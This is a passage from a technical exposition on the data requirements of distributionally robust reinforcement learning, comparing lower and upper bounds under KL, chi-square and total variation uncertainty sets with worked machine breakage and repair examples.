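
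The divergence per visit has a simple upper bound. For two single trials,

KL( Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q) ) ≤ (p − q)² / ( q(1 − q) ),

which is close to Δ²/(α + Δ) here, and the bound with p and q exchanged is close to Δ²/α. When Δ is much smaller than α, the true divergence is about half of that. As with the rare coins, a fixed Δ is easier to detect when α is small. But the Δ in this proof shrinks in proportion to α, so the divergence Δ²/α does too.

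The number of visits depends on coverage. In Shi and Chi's log, most trajectories start with the machine already broken, although the learned policy is judged by its value from the running state. Let b be the probability that a logged trajectory starts in the running state, with b at most 1/2, and suppose that the behaviour policy picks each action half the time. The safer action then appears at step 1 with probability b/2. The optimal robust policy takes it with certainty, which the definition of C_rob clips to 1/S. Apart from a negligible correction at later steps,

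C_rob = (1/S) / (b/2) = 2/(Sb),

so K trajectories contain Kb = 2K/(S·C_rob) informative visits on average.

The product S·C_rob therefore equals 2/b, and in this proof it measures only how rarely the log contains the decision that matters. Doubling S by adding states that nobody visits halves C_rob and leaves the threshold unchanged. The factor S belongs in the bound because the theorem concerns a class of problems with given S and C_rob, but it doesn't come from S separate decisions that a learner has to get right.

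### The bound

Everything now fits together. Leaving out constant factors, and using P_min = α because the safer action's chance of breaking the machine is the smallest positive probability under the optimal robust policy, the steps are

- difference between the actions: Δ ≈ P_min·σε/H
- KL divergence per visit: Δ²/P_min ≈ P_min·σ²ε²/H²
- visits before the total reaches log 2: H² / (P_min·σ²ε²)
- trajectories: K ≈ S·C_rob·H² / (P_min·σ²ε²)
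- logged transitions: KH ≈ S·C_rob·H³ / (P_min·σ²ε²).

The last line is the order of the lower bound in the large-radius case of Shi and Chi's Theorem 2.

Two of the three factors of H arise because a single mistake affects H − 1 later rewards, and the KL calculation squares that effect. The third arises because each trajectory adds H transitions to the dataset, at most one of which carries information about which action is safer. The squared sensitivity also contributes 1/P_min², but a fixed change in an event's probability is easier to detect when the event is rare, which cancels one of those powers and leaves 1/P_min.

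For the example with ε = 21.5, the third line gives about 3 billion visits, roughly 20 times the 145 million from the direct calculation. The difference comes from the omitted constants, mainly because the sensitivity is only 0.37 times 1/(ασ) and is squared in the formula.

Depending on coverage, collecting those visits can require a very large log. If one trajectory in ten starts in the running state, 145 million visits require 1.45 billion trajectories. At 10,000 steps each, that is about 1.5 × 10¹³ transitions, nearly all of which record no change in the machine's state.

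With discounted rewards, Theorem 4 of Shi and Chi gives a threshold for the number N of independent logged transitions of order

S·C_rob / ( P_min (1 − γ)² σ² ε² ).

The mechanism is the same in the discounted setting, but the kernel can't change from one step to the next, so freezing takes extra states. The machine can start in a state that it leaves at once, either for a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or for one that never gives a reward. Later rewards of 1 then have a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ) instead of H − 1. With γ = 0.9999 that is 9,999, as in the example, and the gap is again 43.

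The discounted formula has the square of the effective horizon where the finite-horizon formula has a cube, because the discounted log consists of independent transitions instead of whole trajectories. If a tenth of these transitions come from the starting state, 145 million visits to it take about 1.45 billion transitions, which is also the number of trajectories in the finite-horizon log. Clipping gives the factor S as before if there are at least 1/(1 − γ) states. With fewer states, the clip at 1/S has no effect, because the optimal policy spends only a share 1 − γ of its discounted time in the starting state.

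### The conditions on the theorem

The large-radius case of Theorem 2 has four main conditions:

- H ≥ 2e⁸, which is about 5,962
- P_min ≤ 1/H
- log(1/P_min) − 6 ≤ σ ≤ log(1/P_min) − 5
- ε ≤ H / ( 384e⁶ log(1/P_min) ).

The second condition means that the nominal risk reduces the total reward over an episode by less than one step's reward. Together, the two conditions make log(1/P_min) at least 8.69, so the smallest radius the theorem covers is about 2.7.

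The theorem applies only when ε is very small. In the example, the upper limit is about 0.005, or one two-millionth of the horizon, while the robust values are in the thousands. At ε = 0.004, the same first-order calculation puts the threshold at about 4 × 10¹⁵ visits. The shortfall of 21 is far above the theorem's limit, but the two-point method still applies directly and gives the threshold of 145 million visits. The limit therefore comes from how the general proof controls its approximations, and learning can require a lot of data even when ε is much larger.

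For a given P_min, the theorem's condition on σ allows a band of radii exactly one unit wide. At P_min = 10⁻⁶, the band runs from 7.82 to 8.82. This is below log(1/P_min) = 13.8, the radius at which breaking becomes certain in the worst case.

Although the band is narrow, the lower bound within it shows that no algorithm can guarantee a sample size polynomial in S, C_rob, H, σ and 1/ε alone at every radius and for every nominal kernel. As P_min shrinks and σ stays within the band, both σ and the largest 1/ε needed for the argument grow only like log(1/P_min). The lower bound grows almost like 1/P_min, so it exceeds any given polynomial in these quantities once P_min is small enough.

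The same calculation shows that the theorem cannot separate the effect of rare transitions on the data requirement from the effect of a large radius. Inside the band, 1/P_min is always between e⁵ and e⁶ times e^σ (roughly 150 to 400 times), so a bound that grows like 1/P_min and one that grows like e^σ are the same there up to a constant factor. The result is therefore compatible with an algorithm whose data requirement grows exponentially with the radius and does not depend on P_min at all. Separating the two effects would require varying P_min or the radius while holding the other fixed, and the band leaves almost no room for that.

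It would also be a mistake to conclude from the factor 1/σ² that learning gets easier as the radius grows. At P_min = 10⁻⁶, the formula falls by about a fifth across the whole band, which is small beside the unspecified constant in front of it. The exact sensitivity actually moves the other way:

| Radius σ | Worst-case survival probability x | Exact sensitivity | 1/(ασ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.82 | 0.386 | 43,000 | 128,000 |
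| 8.32 | 0.351 | 45,000 | 120,000 |
| 8.82 | 0.317 | 46,900 | 113,000 |

For a fixed difference between the actions, a larger radius in this band slightly *increases* the value lost by choosing the wrong action. The σ in the formula stands in for log(1/α), which appears in the derivative. The two are of the same order inside the band, so Shi and Chi could have written log²(1/P_min) in place of σ² and changed the theorem by at most a constant factor.

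At σ = 8.32, the policy must withstand an environment in which a one-in-a-million failure happens 65% of the time. Even in the mildest problem the theorem allows, the worst kernel raises the failure probability from a nominal value of about one in 6,000 to 39%. A designer who expects failures to become ten times more common would use a much smaller radius. The large-radius case gives no bound at the radii of 0.01 and 0.1 in the earlier machine examples, because the second and third conditions cannot both hold there.

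The sensitivity formula holds at every radius below log(1/α), not only in this band. This suggests that the difficulty extends beyond the theorem's conditions, though a derivative is not a lower bound. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier lower bounds for KL sets cover only a limited range of radii, and they prove one that holds at any radius for a learner with a simulator.

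## How does the cost change over the whole range of KL radii?

Shi and Chi's large-radius theorem leaves open whether rare transitions or a large radius make learning expensive. Wang and colleagues show that both do. They assume a generative model that returns N samples from every state-action pair, and for 1−γ ≤ σ < log(1/P_min) they prove two lower bounds on the total number of samples, of order

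SA·σe^σ / ( (1−γ)⁴ε² ) and SA·σ² / ( (1−γ)² P_min ε² ).

Each bound comes from its own pair of problems, so both hold at once. Both omit logarithmic factors. For radii below 1−γ, Wang and colleagues use a separate lower bound that Shi and Chi prove for small radii. It is of order S·C_rob/((1−γ)³ε²), which becomes SA/((1−γ)³ε²) when every state-action pair gets the same number of samples. This is also the minimax rate for ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator, so we call it "the standard rate".

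In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) proved a lower bound for a general family of distances that includes KL divergence. They could not state the bound explicitly for KL because the worst-case probability has no closed form as a function of the nominal one. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating the equation that defines the worst case and bounding the derivative.

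### A repair that the worst case drags out

The bound with e^σ comes from a problem with two states. A broken machine earns nothing, and at each step the operator tries one of two repair methods. Once a repair succeeds, the machine runs forever and earns 1 per step. The better method fails with probability p and the other with a slightly higher probability q. Swapping the methods gives the second problem of the pair. If a method fails with probability y under the worst kernel, always using it has the robust value

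V = γ(1−y) / ( (1−γ)(1−γy) ).

Wang and colleagues set p = γe^{−σ/γ}, which guarantees that y exceeds γ, so in the worst case a repair takes longer, on average, than the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, the better method fails 36% of the time under the nominal kernel and needs 1.6 attempts on average. Under the worst kernel, it fails 99.7% of the time and needs about 370 attempts on average, which reduces its value from 98 to 21.

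A small difference in y now has a large effect on value. The values of the two methods differ by γ(y_q − y_p) / ((1−γy_p)(1−γy_q)), and both factors in the denominator are below 2(1−γ), so the gap is at least of order (y_q − y_p)/(1−γ)². One power of 1/(1−γ) arises because a successful repair brings in rewards for the rest of the horizon. The other arises because the operator uses the chosen method repeatedly, so its disadvantage builds up, whereas the decision in Shi and Chi's breakage problem happens only once.

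The remaining factors depend on how well the samples reveal the better method. Raising p by a small fraction c raises y by roughly c, divided by a logarithmic factor of at most the order of σ + log(2/(1−γ)). A value gap of 2ε therefore needs c to be about (1−γ)²ε, up to that factor. One sample from each method contributes a KL divergence of about c²p/(1−p), which gives

N ≈ ( (1−p)/p ) × 1 / ( (1−γ)⁴ε² ).

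The ratio (1−p)/p is at least e^σ − 1. This bound is close to σ when σ is small and close to e^σ when σ is large, and the theorem uses σe^σ to cover both cases. The sample condition in the proof contains σe^σ/(1+σ), so the extra factor of σ at large radii is one of the logarithmic factors that the stated rate omits.

The standard rate scales with only the third power of 1/(1−γ). Without robustness, a repair can last the whole horizon only if success is also rare in the data, and a given difference between two small probabilities is easier to detect, which saves one power. When σ is at least 1, success can be rare under the worst kernel but common in the data. The repair can then last the whole horizon under that kernel, while the learner's estimates have the greater sampling noise of a common event, so the saving is lost. At σ = 1−γ, the full saving returns and the bound equals the standard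 rate.

### Rare failures at an ordinary radius

The repair problem fixes the value of P_min. For σ ≥ 1, it equals p, which is slightly below e^{−σ}. Adding a state that the machine never reaches, with a rarer transition out of it, lowers P_min without changing the decision, so the bound also holds for smaller values of P_min. But this argument alone does not rule out an algorithm with no dependence on P_min.

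The bound with 1/P_min excludes that. It uses the discounted breakage problem from Shi and Chi's proof, where the safer action fails with probability P_min. What Wang and colleagues add is a lower bound on the sensitivity at every radius below log(1/P_min). Because KL(y‖x) is convex in y, the worst-case probability of breaking rises above the nominal one by at least about σ/log(1/P_min). The sensitivity is then at least of order σ/P_min, with logarithms in the denominator, and the other steps are as before:

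- difference between the actions: Δ ≈ P_min(1−γ)ε/σ
- KL divergence per sample: Δ²/P_min
- samples per pair: N ≈ σ² / ( P_min(1−γ)²ε² ).

This bound is consistent with Shi and Chi's, although σ² is in the numerator here and in the denominator there. With its logarithms restored, the new bound contains the factors (σ/log(1/P_min))² and 1/log²(1/P_min). In Shi and Chi's band, σ is close to log(1/P_min), so the first factor is about 1 and the second is about 1/σ². At smaller radii the first factor reduces the bound, because an adversary limited to a small radius can do little with a rare failure.

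With σ fixed at 1, the bound grows like 1/P_min, up to logarithmic factors, as P_min shrinks, so no algorithm can succeed with a sample size that depends only on S, A, γ, ε and the radius. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had already warned that estimates under a KL set can converge arbitrarily slowly without a lower limit on the transition probabilities.

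The theorems again hold only for small ε, though the limit is less strict than Shi and Chi's. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, the stated limit is about 0.016, while values can be as high as 100. The statement of the 1/P_min bound gives the same limit, but its proof also requires ε to be below a second limit, which shrinks to zero as σ approaches log(1/P_min).

### When the worst next state takes all the probability

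When σ reaches log(1/P_min), the uncertainty set at every state-action pair contains the worst kernel that any KL set can contain. This kernel moves with certainty to s⁻, the worst next state reachable from the pair. As in the machine example, its KL divergence from the nominal kernel is log(1/p), where p is the nominal probability of s⁻. This is at most log(1/P_min) because p is at least P_min.

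The robust Bellman equation then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over reachable s′ of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The objective no longer depends on the transition probabilities, only on which next states are possible. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied this objective under the name "worst path", because the agent maximises the smallest possible total reward. They point out that the learner only needs to know which states connect to which. This is difficult to learn because a next state missing from the data may be impossible or merely rare.

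*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) shows that with a simulator the worst-path problem takes on the order of SA/P_min samples, and that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. After N samples from a given state-action pair, its worst next state is still missing with probability at most (1−P_min)^N ≤ e^{−N·P_min}. Summing over all SA pairs, N = log(SA/δ)/P_min samples from each are enough to see every pair's worst next state with probability at least 1−δ. The learner's values are then exactly right. Until then, they can only be too high, because a missing state can only make an action look better than it is.

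Neither ε nor γ appears in the rate because a learner has no error left to reduce once its data include the relevant states, but may be wrong by almost the whole value of the problem if the data leave one out.

For the lower bound, Wang and colleagues modify the breakage problem so that one action is perfectly safe and the other breaks the machine with probability P_min. Their robust values are γ/(1−γ) and 0. A single breakage identifies the risky action for certain, so the KL divergence between the two problems is infinite and the usual calculation gives no useful bound. The overlap still gives one. The only datasets possible in both problems are those with no breakage, which have probability (1−P_min)^N in each. If N ≤ 1/(4P_min), this probability is at least 3/4, so every learner fails with probability at least 3/8 on one of the two problems.

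If an algorithm plugs estimated probabilities into the KL set and underestimates the probability of s⁻, its estimated set may not contain the kernel that moves there with certainty. Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm attains the SA/P_min rate once σ ≥ log(4/(3P_min)), which is about 0.29 above the threshold. Between the threshold and that value, the method of Deng and colleagues attains the rate. It takes the minimum over observed next states directly, so it can be used only when σ is known to be past the threshold.

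Deng and colleagues found the same drop in a related problem. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, and applying it at every step is the same as allowing an adversary to multiply any transition probability by up to 1/τ. Such a change has KL divergence at most log(1/τ), so τ corresponds to e^{−σ}. Their lower bound for small τ is of order SA/((1−γ)⁴τε²), which matches the e^σ bound with τ = e^{−σ}. It grows without limit as τ falls, but the problems used to prove it contain transitions with probability below τ. When τ ≤ P_min, no such transitions exist, and the rate is SA/P_min.

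### What an algorithm can achieve with a simulator

Wang and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm. It draws N samples from every pair, estimates the nominal kernel from the observed frequencies, and solves the robust Bellman equation around the estimate. For σ ≤ 1 it needs at most the standard rate times

B(σ) = min{ e^{2σ/P_min}, 1 + 2√σ/P_min, 2/P_min } + √σ/(1−γ),

up to constants and logarithms. The table gives upper and lower bounds as multiples of the standard rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), except in the last row. For σ > 1 it leaves out powers of σ, which are at most logarithmic in 1/P_min.

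| Radius | Upper bound | Lower bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ ≤ min{(1−γ)², P_min} | 1 | 1 | none |
| from there to 1−γ | B(σ) | 1 | B(σ) |
| 1−γ ≤ σ ≤ 1 | B(σ) | max{ σ/(1−γ), σ²(1−γ)/P_min } | 1/√σ if P_min ≥ 1−γ; otherwise min{ (1−γ)/(√σ·P_min), 1/((1−γ)σ^{3/2}) } |
| 1 < σ < log(1/P_min) | 1/P_min + e^σ/(1−γ) | max{ e^σ/(1−γ), (1−γ)/P_min } | at most 1/(1−γ), and none once e^σ ≥ (1−γ)/P_min |
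| σ ≥ log(1/P_min) | SA/P_min samples in all | SA/P_min samples in all | none |

The best earlier upper bound, by Li, Wang and Si, was of order SA/(P_min(1−γ)⁴ε²). They proved it for uncertainty sets in which the adversary has one budget per state, shared between the actions. Unlike some older bounds, the bound stays finite as σ goes to zero, but it doesn't return to the standard rate.

The new bound does return to it when σ is below both P_min and (1−γ)². At σ = P_min, the worst kernel can multiply the probability of a rare event by at most about e, so no transition's importance is far out of proportion to its frequency in the data. At σ = (1−γ)², by Pinsker's inequality, the worst kernel can shift less than 1−γ of the probability in one step, so the nominal and worst-case environments differ in fewer than one transition on average over the effective horizon.

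Robustness requires no extra data in this regime because the radius is so small that the transition probabilities can barely change. With γ = 0.99 and P_min = 10⁻⁶, the radius can be at most 10⁻⁶, so a breakage rate of 10% can rise only to 10.04%.

The least settled region lies just above, around σ = 1−γ. With the same γ and P_min, the lower bound at σ = 0.01 is no more than the standard rate, while the upper bound is about 10⁵ times larger, ignoring constants, so modest robustness could require almost no extra data or thousands of times as much. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues put the gap at no more than max{1/(1−γ), (1−γ)/P_min} at every radius, which would be 10⁴ here, but their theorems don't support that. For very small P_min and σ between 1−γ and √(1−γ), one of their comparison tables also lists only the standard rate as the lower bound, although their theorems give a higher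 one.

### One case from small radii to large

Rates without constants and logarithms predict actual sample sizes poorly, so the table comes from applying the two-point method directly to both pairs of problems, with γ = 0.99, P_min = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.001. For each radius, it gives the number of samples per state-action pair at which the KL divergence reaches log 2.

| Radius σ | Repair problem | Breakage problem |
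|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 13 | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Without robustness, the hardest version of the repair problem has a threshold of 1.8 × 10¹⁰. The larger of the two numbers in each row grows from about that level to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ at σ = 20. The breakage problem sets the bound at intermediate radii, and the repair problem sets it at larger radii, with the change somewhere between σ = 10 and σ = 13.

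The worst-path regime begins at σ = log(10⁹) ≈ 20.72. With a thousand state-action pairs and a 5% chance of failure, 9.9 × 10⁹ samples per pair are *enough* at this radius. The number of samples needed falls by a factor of more than 10⁸ between σ = 20 and σ = 20.72, to below the number needed with no robustness, so it is not monotone in the radius.

At σ = 20, a repair still succeeds 0.8% of the time under the worst kernel. That success rate depends on the precise nominal failure rate, so the learner has to estimate a probability of about two in a billion with a relative error below one in ten thousand. Past the threshold, a method that can fail always fails in the worst case, and its exact failure rate no longer matters. Learning then takes little data, but few designers would choose such a radius for that reason, because almost nothing about the environment affects the policy, not even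 whether a failure is likely or has a one-in-a-billion chance.

The comparison with the non-robust problem depends on ε. At ε = 0.01, the non-robust threshold falls to about 1.8 × 10⁸ samples per pair, but the worst-path problem still needs at least 1.4 × 10⁹ because its requirement does not change with ε.

Logarithmic factors can also change which bound is larger. With P_min = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 1, the stated rates make the breakage bound 37 times larger than the repair bound, but the direct calculation makes it less than half as large, 1.1 × 10¹¹ against 2.8 × 10¹¹. In this example, P_min would have to be smaller than 10⁻⁶ for the 1/P_min bound to be the larger one.

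The theorems also do not quite reach the threshold from below at a fixed ε. In the table's example, the repair problem has a P_min of at least 10⁻⁹ only up to σ = 20.5. The proof for the breakage problem allows ε = 0.001 only until σ is about 0.012 below the threshold. Wang and colleagues describe their lower bound as covering every radius, which is right if ε may be as small as the proof requires.

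### Equal sampling and logged data

The factor SA appears here because the learner must draw N samples from every state-action pair, even though only two of them carry any information. Like the factor S in Shi and Chi's bound, it doesn't count separate decisions that the learner has to get right. Within each of the two pairs of problems, the transitions differ only for the two actions in the starting state. The proofs show that N samples of each of those actions are too few, which makes a total of NSA samples too few.

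A learner that can choose its queries could make them all at the starting state and would need only 2N queries. Proving a bound with SA for such a learner would require hiding the decisive choice among many states and actions, so that the learner can't determine in advance where it is.

A learner working from an offline log can't choose which state-action pairs to sample, so a natural guess is that S·C_rob replaces SA in the bound. Shi and Chi prove bounds of this form for σ up to the order of 1−γ and in a narrow band at large radii. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues prove one for the radii in between.

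The repair problem looks suited to it. Under the worst kernel, the optimal robust policy spends more than half of its discounted time with the machine still broken, so the clip at 1/S in C_rob takes effect even with two states. If the log contains the better method less often than any other state-action pair that the optimal policy needs, that method accounts for a share 1/(S·C_rob) of the logged transitions. Multiplying the threshold by S·C_rob would then give a bound of order S·C_rob·σe^σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²). This is a sketch, and a proof would have to check the conditions on the initial state and the behaviour policy.

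In the worst-path regime, the substitution fails for a more basic reason. The optimal robust policy in this regime's hard pair takes the perfectly safe action, so the offline P_min, which covers only that policy's actions, equals 1. The difficulty comes from the other action's rare failure, which a bound proportional to 1/P_min would not reflect at all. A bound for logged data would need a quantity that measures that failure.

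A result by Du and colleagues suggests how limited coverage adds to the data needed. Their learner has no simulator, so it must reach a state before it can try an action there. Its total shortfall stays bounded however many episodes it plays, but the bound's denominator contains both the smallest transition probability at each state-action pair and the probability of visiting that pair. If the learner reaches a pair in one episode out of a hundred, and a particular next state follows once in a thousand visits, that next state takes about 100,000 episodes to appear once.

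## Does the cost depend on how the shift is measured?

KL divergence is one of several ways to define which environments count as close to the nominal one. Two common alternatives are the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, and the chi-square divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x),

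in which a change counts for more if Q gives the outcome a small probability. Each defines an uncertainty set of radius σ in the same way as KL, with a separate limit at every state-action pair. The table applies all three to the machine from the earlier examples, with σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Measure | Worst breakage probability, full speed | Robust value, full speed | Worst breakage probability, low speed | Robust value, low speed |
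|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.257 | 3.02 | 0 | 4 |
| Chi-square | 0.195 | 3.63 | 0 | 4 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 3.57 | 0.100 | 2.11 |

The slow machine never breaks in the nominal environment, so it never breaks in any environment in a KL or chi-square set. It can break in a total variation set, because moving a tenth of the probability onto a nominally impossible event gives a total variation distance of only 0.1. The optimal robust policy therefore runs the machine at full speed under total variation and slowly under KL and chi-square.

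The measure also affects how much data the learner needs. Shi and colleagues proved that a learner with a simulator never needs more data than in ordinary reinforcement learning, up to logarithmic factors, when the shift is measured by total variation, but can need far more when it is measured by chi-square divergence.

### How far the worst case moves

Suppose an action succeeds with nominal probability p and otherwise fails, and failure leads to the worse state. Under total variation, a kernel with success probability x is at distance |p − x|, so the worst case is

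x = p − σ, as long as p ≥ σ.

The worst-case sensitivity is exactly 1. Under chi-square, the divergence is (p − x)²/(p(1−p)). Setting it equal to σ gives

x = p − √( σp(1−p) ), as long as p ≥ σ/(1+σ),

and differentiating gives the sensitivity

1 + √σ·(2p − 1) / ( 2√(p(1−p)) ).

When failure is rare, this sensitivity is close to 1 + ½√(σ/(1−p)), so it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Below the stated limits on p, the worst-case success probability and the sensitivity are both zero.

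With more than two next states, duality gives similar expressions. Write [V]_α for the next value V capped at α. The worst-case expectation of V is the maximum over α of

- E[V]_α − σ(α − min V) for total variation
- E[V]_α − √( σ·Var[V]_α ) for chi-square,

with the mean and variance taken under the nominal kernel. For a fixed α, the total variation expression is linear in the nominal probabilities, while the chi-square one also contains a standard deviation.

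Sensitivity alone doesn't determine the amount of data. Suppose the learner must choose between two actions whose success probabilities differ by Δ. Each wrong choice lowers the worst-case success probability by Δ times the sensitivity. The total loss is about that amount multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the decision comes up (the visits) and by the difference in robust value between success and failure (the stake). One sample has a KL divergence of about Δ²/(2p(1−p)). The two-point method then gives a threshold, up to constants, of

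n ≈ p(1−p) × ( sensitivity × visits × stake )² / ε².

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the sensitivity is 1. If a repair succeeds with probability about 1−γ, the number of visits and the stake are both of order 1/(1−γ), and the formula gives the standard rate of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair.

The formula also explains why P_min appears in the KL bounds but not in the chi-square ones. For a failure of small nominal probability α, the product p(1−p) × sensitivity² is about α under total variation and about σ/4 under chi-square, provided α is well below σ. Under KL it grows like 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. Under chi-square, the sensitivity to rare failures is just large enough to offset their small variance. For example, at α = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 1, the chi-square sensitivity is about 500, and 500² × 10⁻⁶ is 0.25.

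### Total variation lowers the stake

A total variation set always contains a kernel that follows the nominal one with probability 1−σ and otherwise jumps to the state with the lowest value. For any policy, let V_max and V_min be its highest and lowest robust values. Rewards are at most 1, so this kernel gives

V_max ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)V_max + γσV_min.

Rewards are also at least 0, so V_min ≥ γV_min. Subtracting gives

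V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / (1 − γ + γσ).

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, no two states can differ in robust value by more than 1.98, compared with up to 100 when there is no adversary. One wrong transition therefore can't cost much, because the adversary would soon have moved the system to the worst state anyway. Shi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and use it to show that, for total variation, the simple algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse for KL sets needs at most

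SA / ( (1−γ)²ε² ) × min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/σ }

samples, up to constants and logarithms. Their lower bound has the same form, so this is the minimax rate. It equals the standard rate for σ up to about 1−γ and then falls in proportion to 1/σ.

The hard problems behind the lower bound are another version of the repair problem. A running machine still never breaks in the nominal environment, but it breaks with probability σ under the worst kernel. A repair method whose nominal success probability is below σ never works in the worst case, so Shi and colleagues set both methods' success probabilities slightly above max{1−γ, σ}.

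For σ above 1−γ, the stake is about 1/σ, since a repaired machine lasts only about 1/σ steps. The machine keeps returning to the broken state, so the number of visits is still of order 1/(1−γ). With p of order σ, the threshold is

σ × ( 1/((1−γ)σ) )² / ε² = 1 / ( (1−γ)²σε² )

per state-action pair.

The theorem covers radii up to 1 − c₀, where c₀ is a constant no larger than 1/8, and ε up to c₀/(256(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99, the largest ε it allows is about 0.05, which is small compared with values as high as 100. Unlike the limits in the KL theorems, this limit doesn't shrink as transitions become rarer.

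### Chi-square keeps the stake and removes the rarity

Shi and colleagues use the same two repair methods for chi-square, but now a running machine is safe even under the worst kernel. The stake can therefore be as large as 1/(1−γ). For σ of at least (1−γ)/4, they choose the success probabilities

q = σ/(1+σ) and p = q + Δ.

The worst-case success probability is exactly zero at q and slightly above zero at p. At p, success is therefore rare in the worst case even though it is common in the data, as in the repair problem for KL. When σ = 1, the variance p(1−p) is about ¼ and the sensitivity is 1, so the threshold is 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) per pair. This is the same order as for KL sets with σ near 1 and larger than the standard rate by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

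Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues has three regimes. Up to constants, the lower bounds per state-action pair are

| Radius σ | Lower bound × ε² | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| below (1−γ)/4 | 1/(1−γ)³ | 10⁶ |
| from there to about 1/(1−γ) | σ / ( (1−γ)⁴(1+σ)⁴ ) | about 10⁷ at its peak, near σ = 1/3 |
| above about 1/(1−γ) | σ | 100 at σ = 100, 10⁶ at σ = 10⁶ |

Taken at face value, the lower bound rises above the standard rate as σ increases, drops to a ten-thousandth of that rate near σ = 100, and then climbs again. Shi and colleagues call this "curious non-monotonic behavior". Their upper bound, SA(1+σ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), increases steadily with σ.

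The dip comes from a loose step in the proof, and a closer look at the same pair of problems removes it. The worst-case success probability u of the better method lies between (1+σ)Δ/2 and (3+σ)Δ. The robust value of using that method is

γu / ( (1−γ)(1−γ+γu) ),

and the other method is worth nothing. If u is at most 1−γ, the gap is at least of order (1+σ)Δ/(1−γ)², so Δ only has to be of order (1−γ)²ε/(1+σ). The proof instead bounds u using the largest Δ it allows, and so ends up with a Δ that is up to (1+σ)² times larger. With the smaller Δ, the KL divergence per sample is of order (1−γ)⁴ε²/σ, and the lower bound becomes

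SA·σ / ( (1−γ)⁴ε² )

for every σ ≥ (1−γ)/4, with ε allowed to be as large as 1/(64(1−γ)).

For σ ≥ 1, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, which establishes how the amount of data needed grows. For σ < 1, a gap of up to a factor of 1/(1−γ) remains, because the upper bound does not return to the standard rate as σ shrinks. Wang and colleagues quote the lower bound of Shi and colleagues as SA/((1−γ)³ε²) × (1 + σ/(1−γ)). This agrees with the calculation here, but for σ > 1 it is larger than the bound in Theorem 4.

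At σ = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the two methods succeed 99.0099% and 99.0103% of the time in the nominal environment. In the worst case, the first never succeeds and the second succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts, which adds about 2 to its robust value. The KL divergence reaches log 2 only after about 4 × 10⁸ samples per state-action pair.

The growth with σ depends on rare transitions, as it does under KL. A chi-square set of radius σ can make an event certain if its nominal probability is at least 1/(1+σ). A KL set needs a radius of log(1+σ) to do the same, so the factor 1+σ in the chi-square bound corresponds to e^σ in the KL bound. Once σ reaches 1/P_min − 1, the chi-square set also contains the kernel that always moves to the worst reachable state. The problem then becomes the worst-path problem, where about SA/P_min samples are enough.

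### Why the earlier lower bounds were too low

The first lower bounds for these sets came from *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, which also assumes a simulator. Yang, Zhang and Zhang used a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs, survives each step with nominal probability p, and never recovers once it breaks. Write g(p) for its worst-case survival probability. Both the visits and the stake then equal 1/(1−γg(p)), and their general bound is

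SA · g′(p)² · p(1−p) / ( (1−γg(p))⁴ε² ),

which is the product formula again. They set p = (2γ−1)/γ, so that the nominal breakage probability is about 1−γ, and kept it there for every radius. This gave

- SA(1−γ)/ε² × min{ 1/(1−γ)⁴, 1/σ⁴ } for total variation
- SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/σ } for chi-square.

Both equal the standard rate when σ is below 1−γ, and both then fall as σ grows.

For total variation, the older bound is too small by a factor of (σ/(1−γ))³. It loses one power of σ/(1−γ) because its construction keeps the breakage probability at 1−γ, when a probability of order σ would be harder to estimate. It loses the other two because the machine cannot be repaired, and the worst kernel breaks it within about 1/σ steps, after which no decisions remain. In the construction of Shi and colleagues, the machine can be repaired and faces the same decision again. At γ = 0.99, σ =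 0.5 and ε = 1, the older bound gives 0.16 samples per state-action pair.

For chi-square, the permanent breakdown completely hides the effect, because the adversary's shift makes the machine fail sooner and the shorter life outweighs the increased sensitivity. At σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the older bound is about 10⁴/ε² per pair, compared with 10⁸/ε² from the repair problem.

The older problem also has only one action, so a learner can't pick a bad policy. It limits how accurately a learner can estimate a robust value, but a bound on learning a policy needs at least two actions, as in the swapped pairs.

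Yang, Zhang and Zhang concluded that robust problems can need less data than ordinary ones when the uncertainty set is large. This is right for total variation but wrong for chi-square near σ = 1. Their bounds could not settle the question, because a lower bound below the standard rate does not rule out a true requirement above it, and their upper bounds were all above the standard rate.

### A larger set that needs less data

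The table compares the three rates at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The middle column leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the result of applying the two-point method directly to the repair problem, also in samples per pair.

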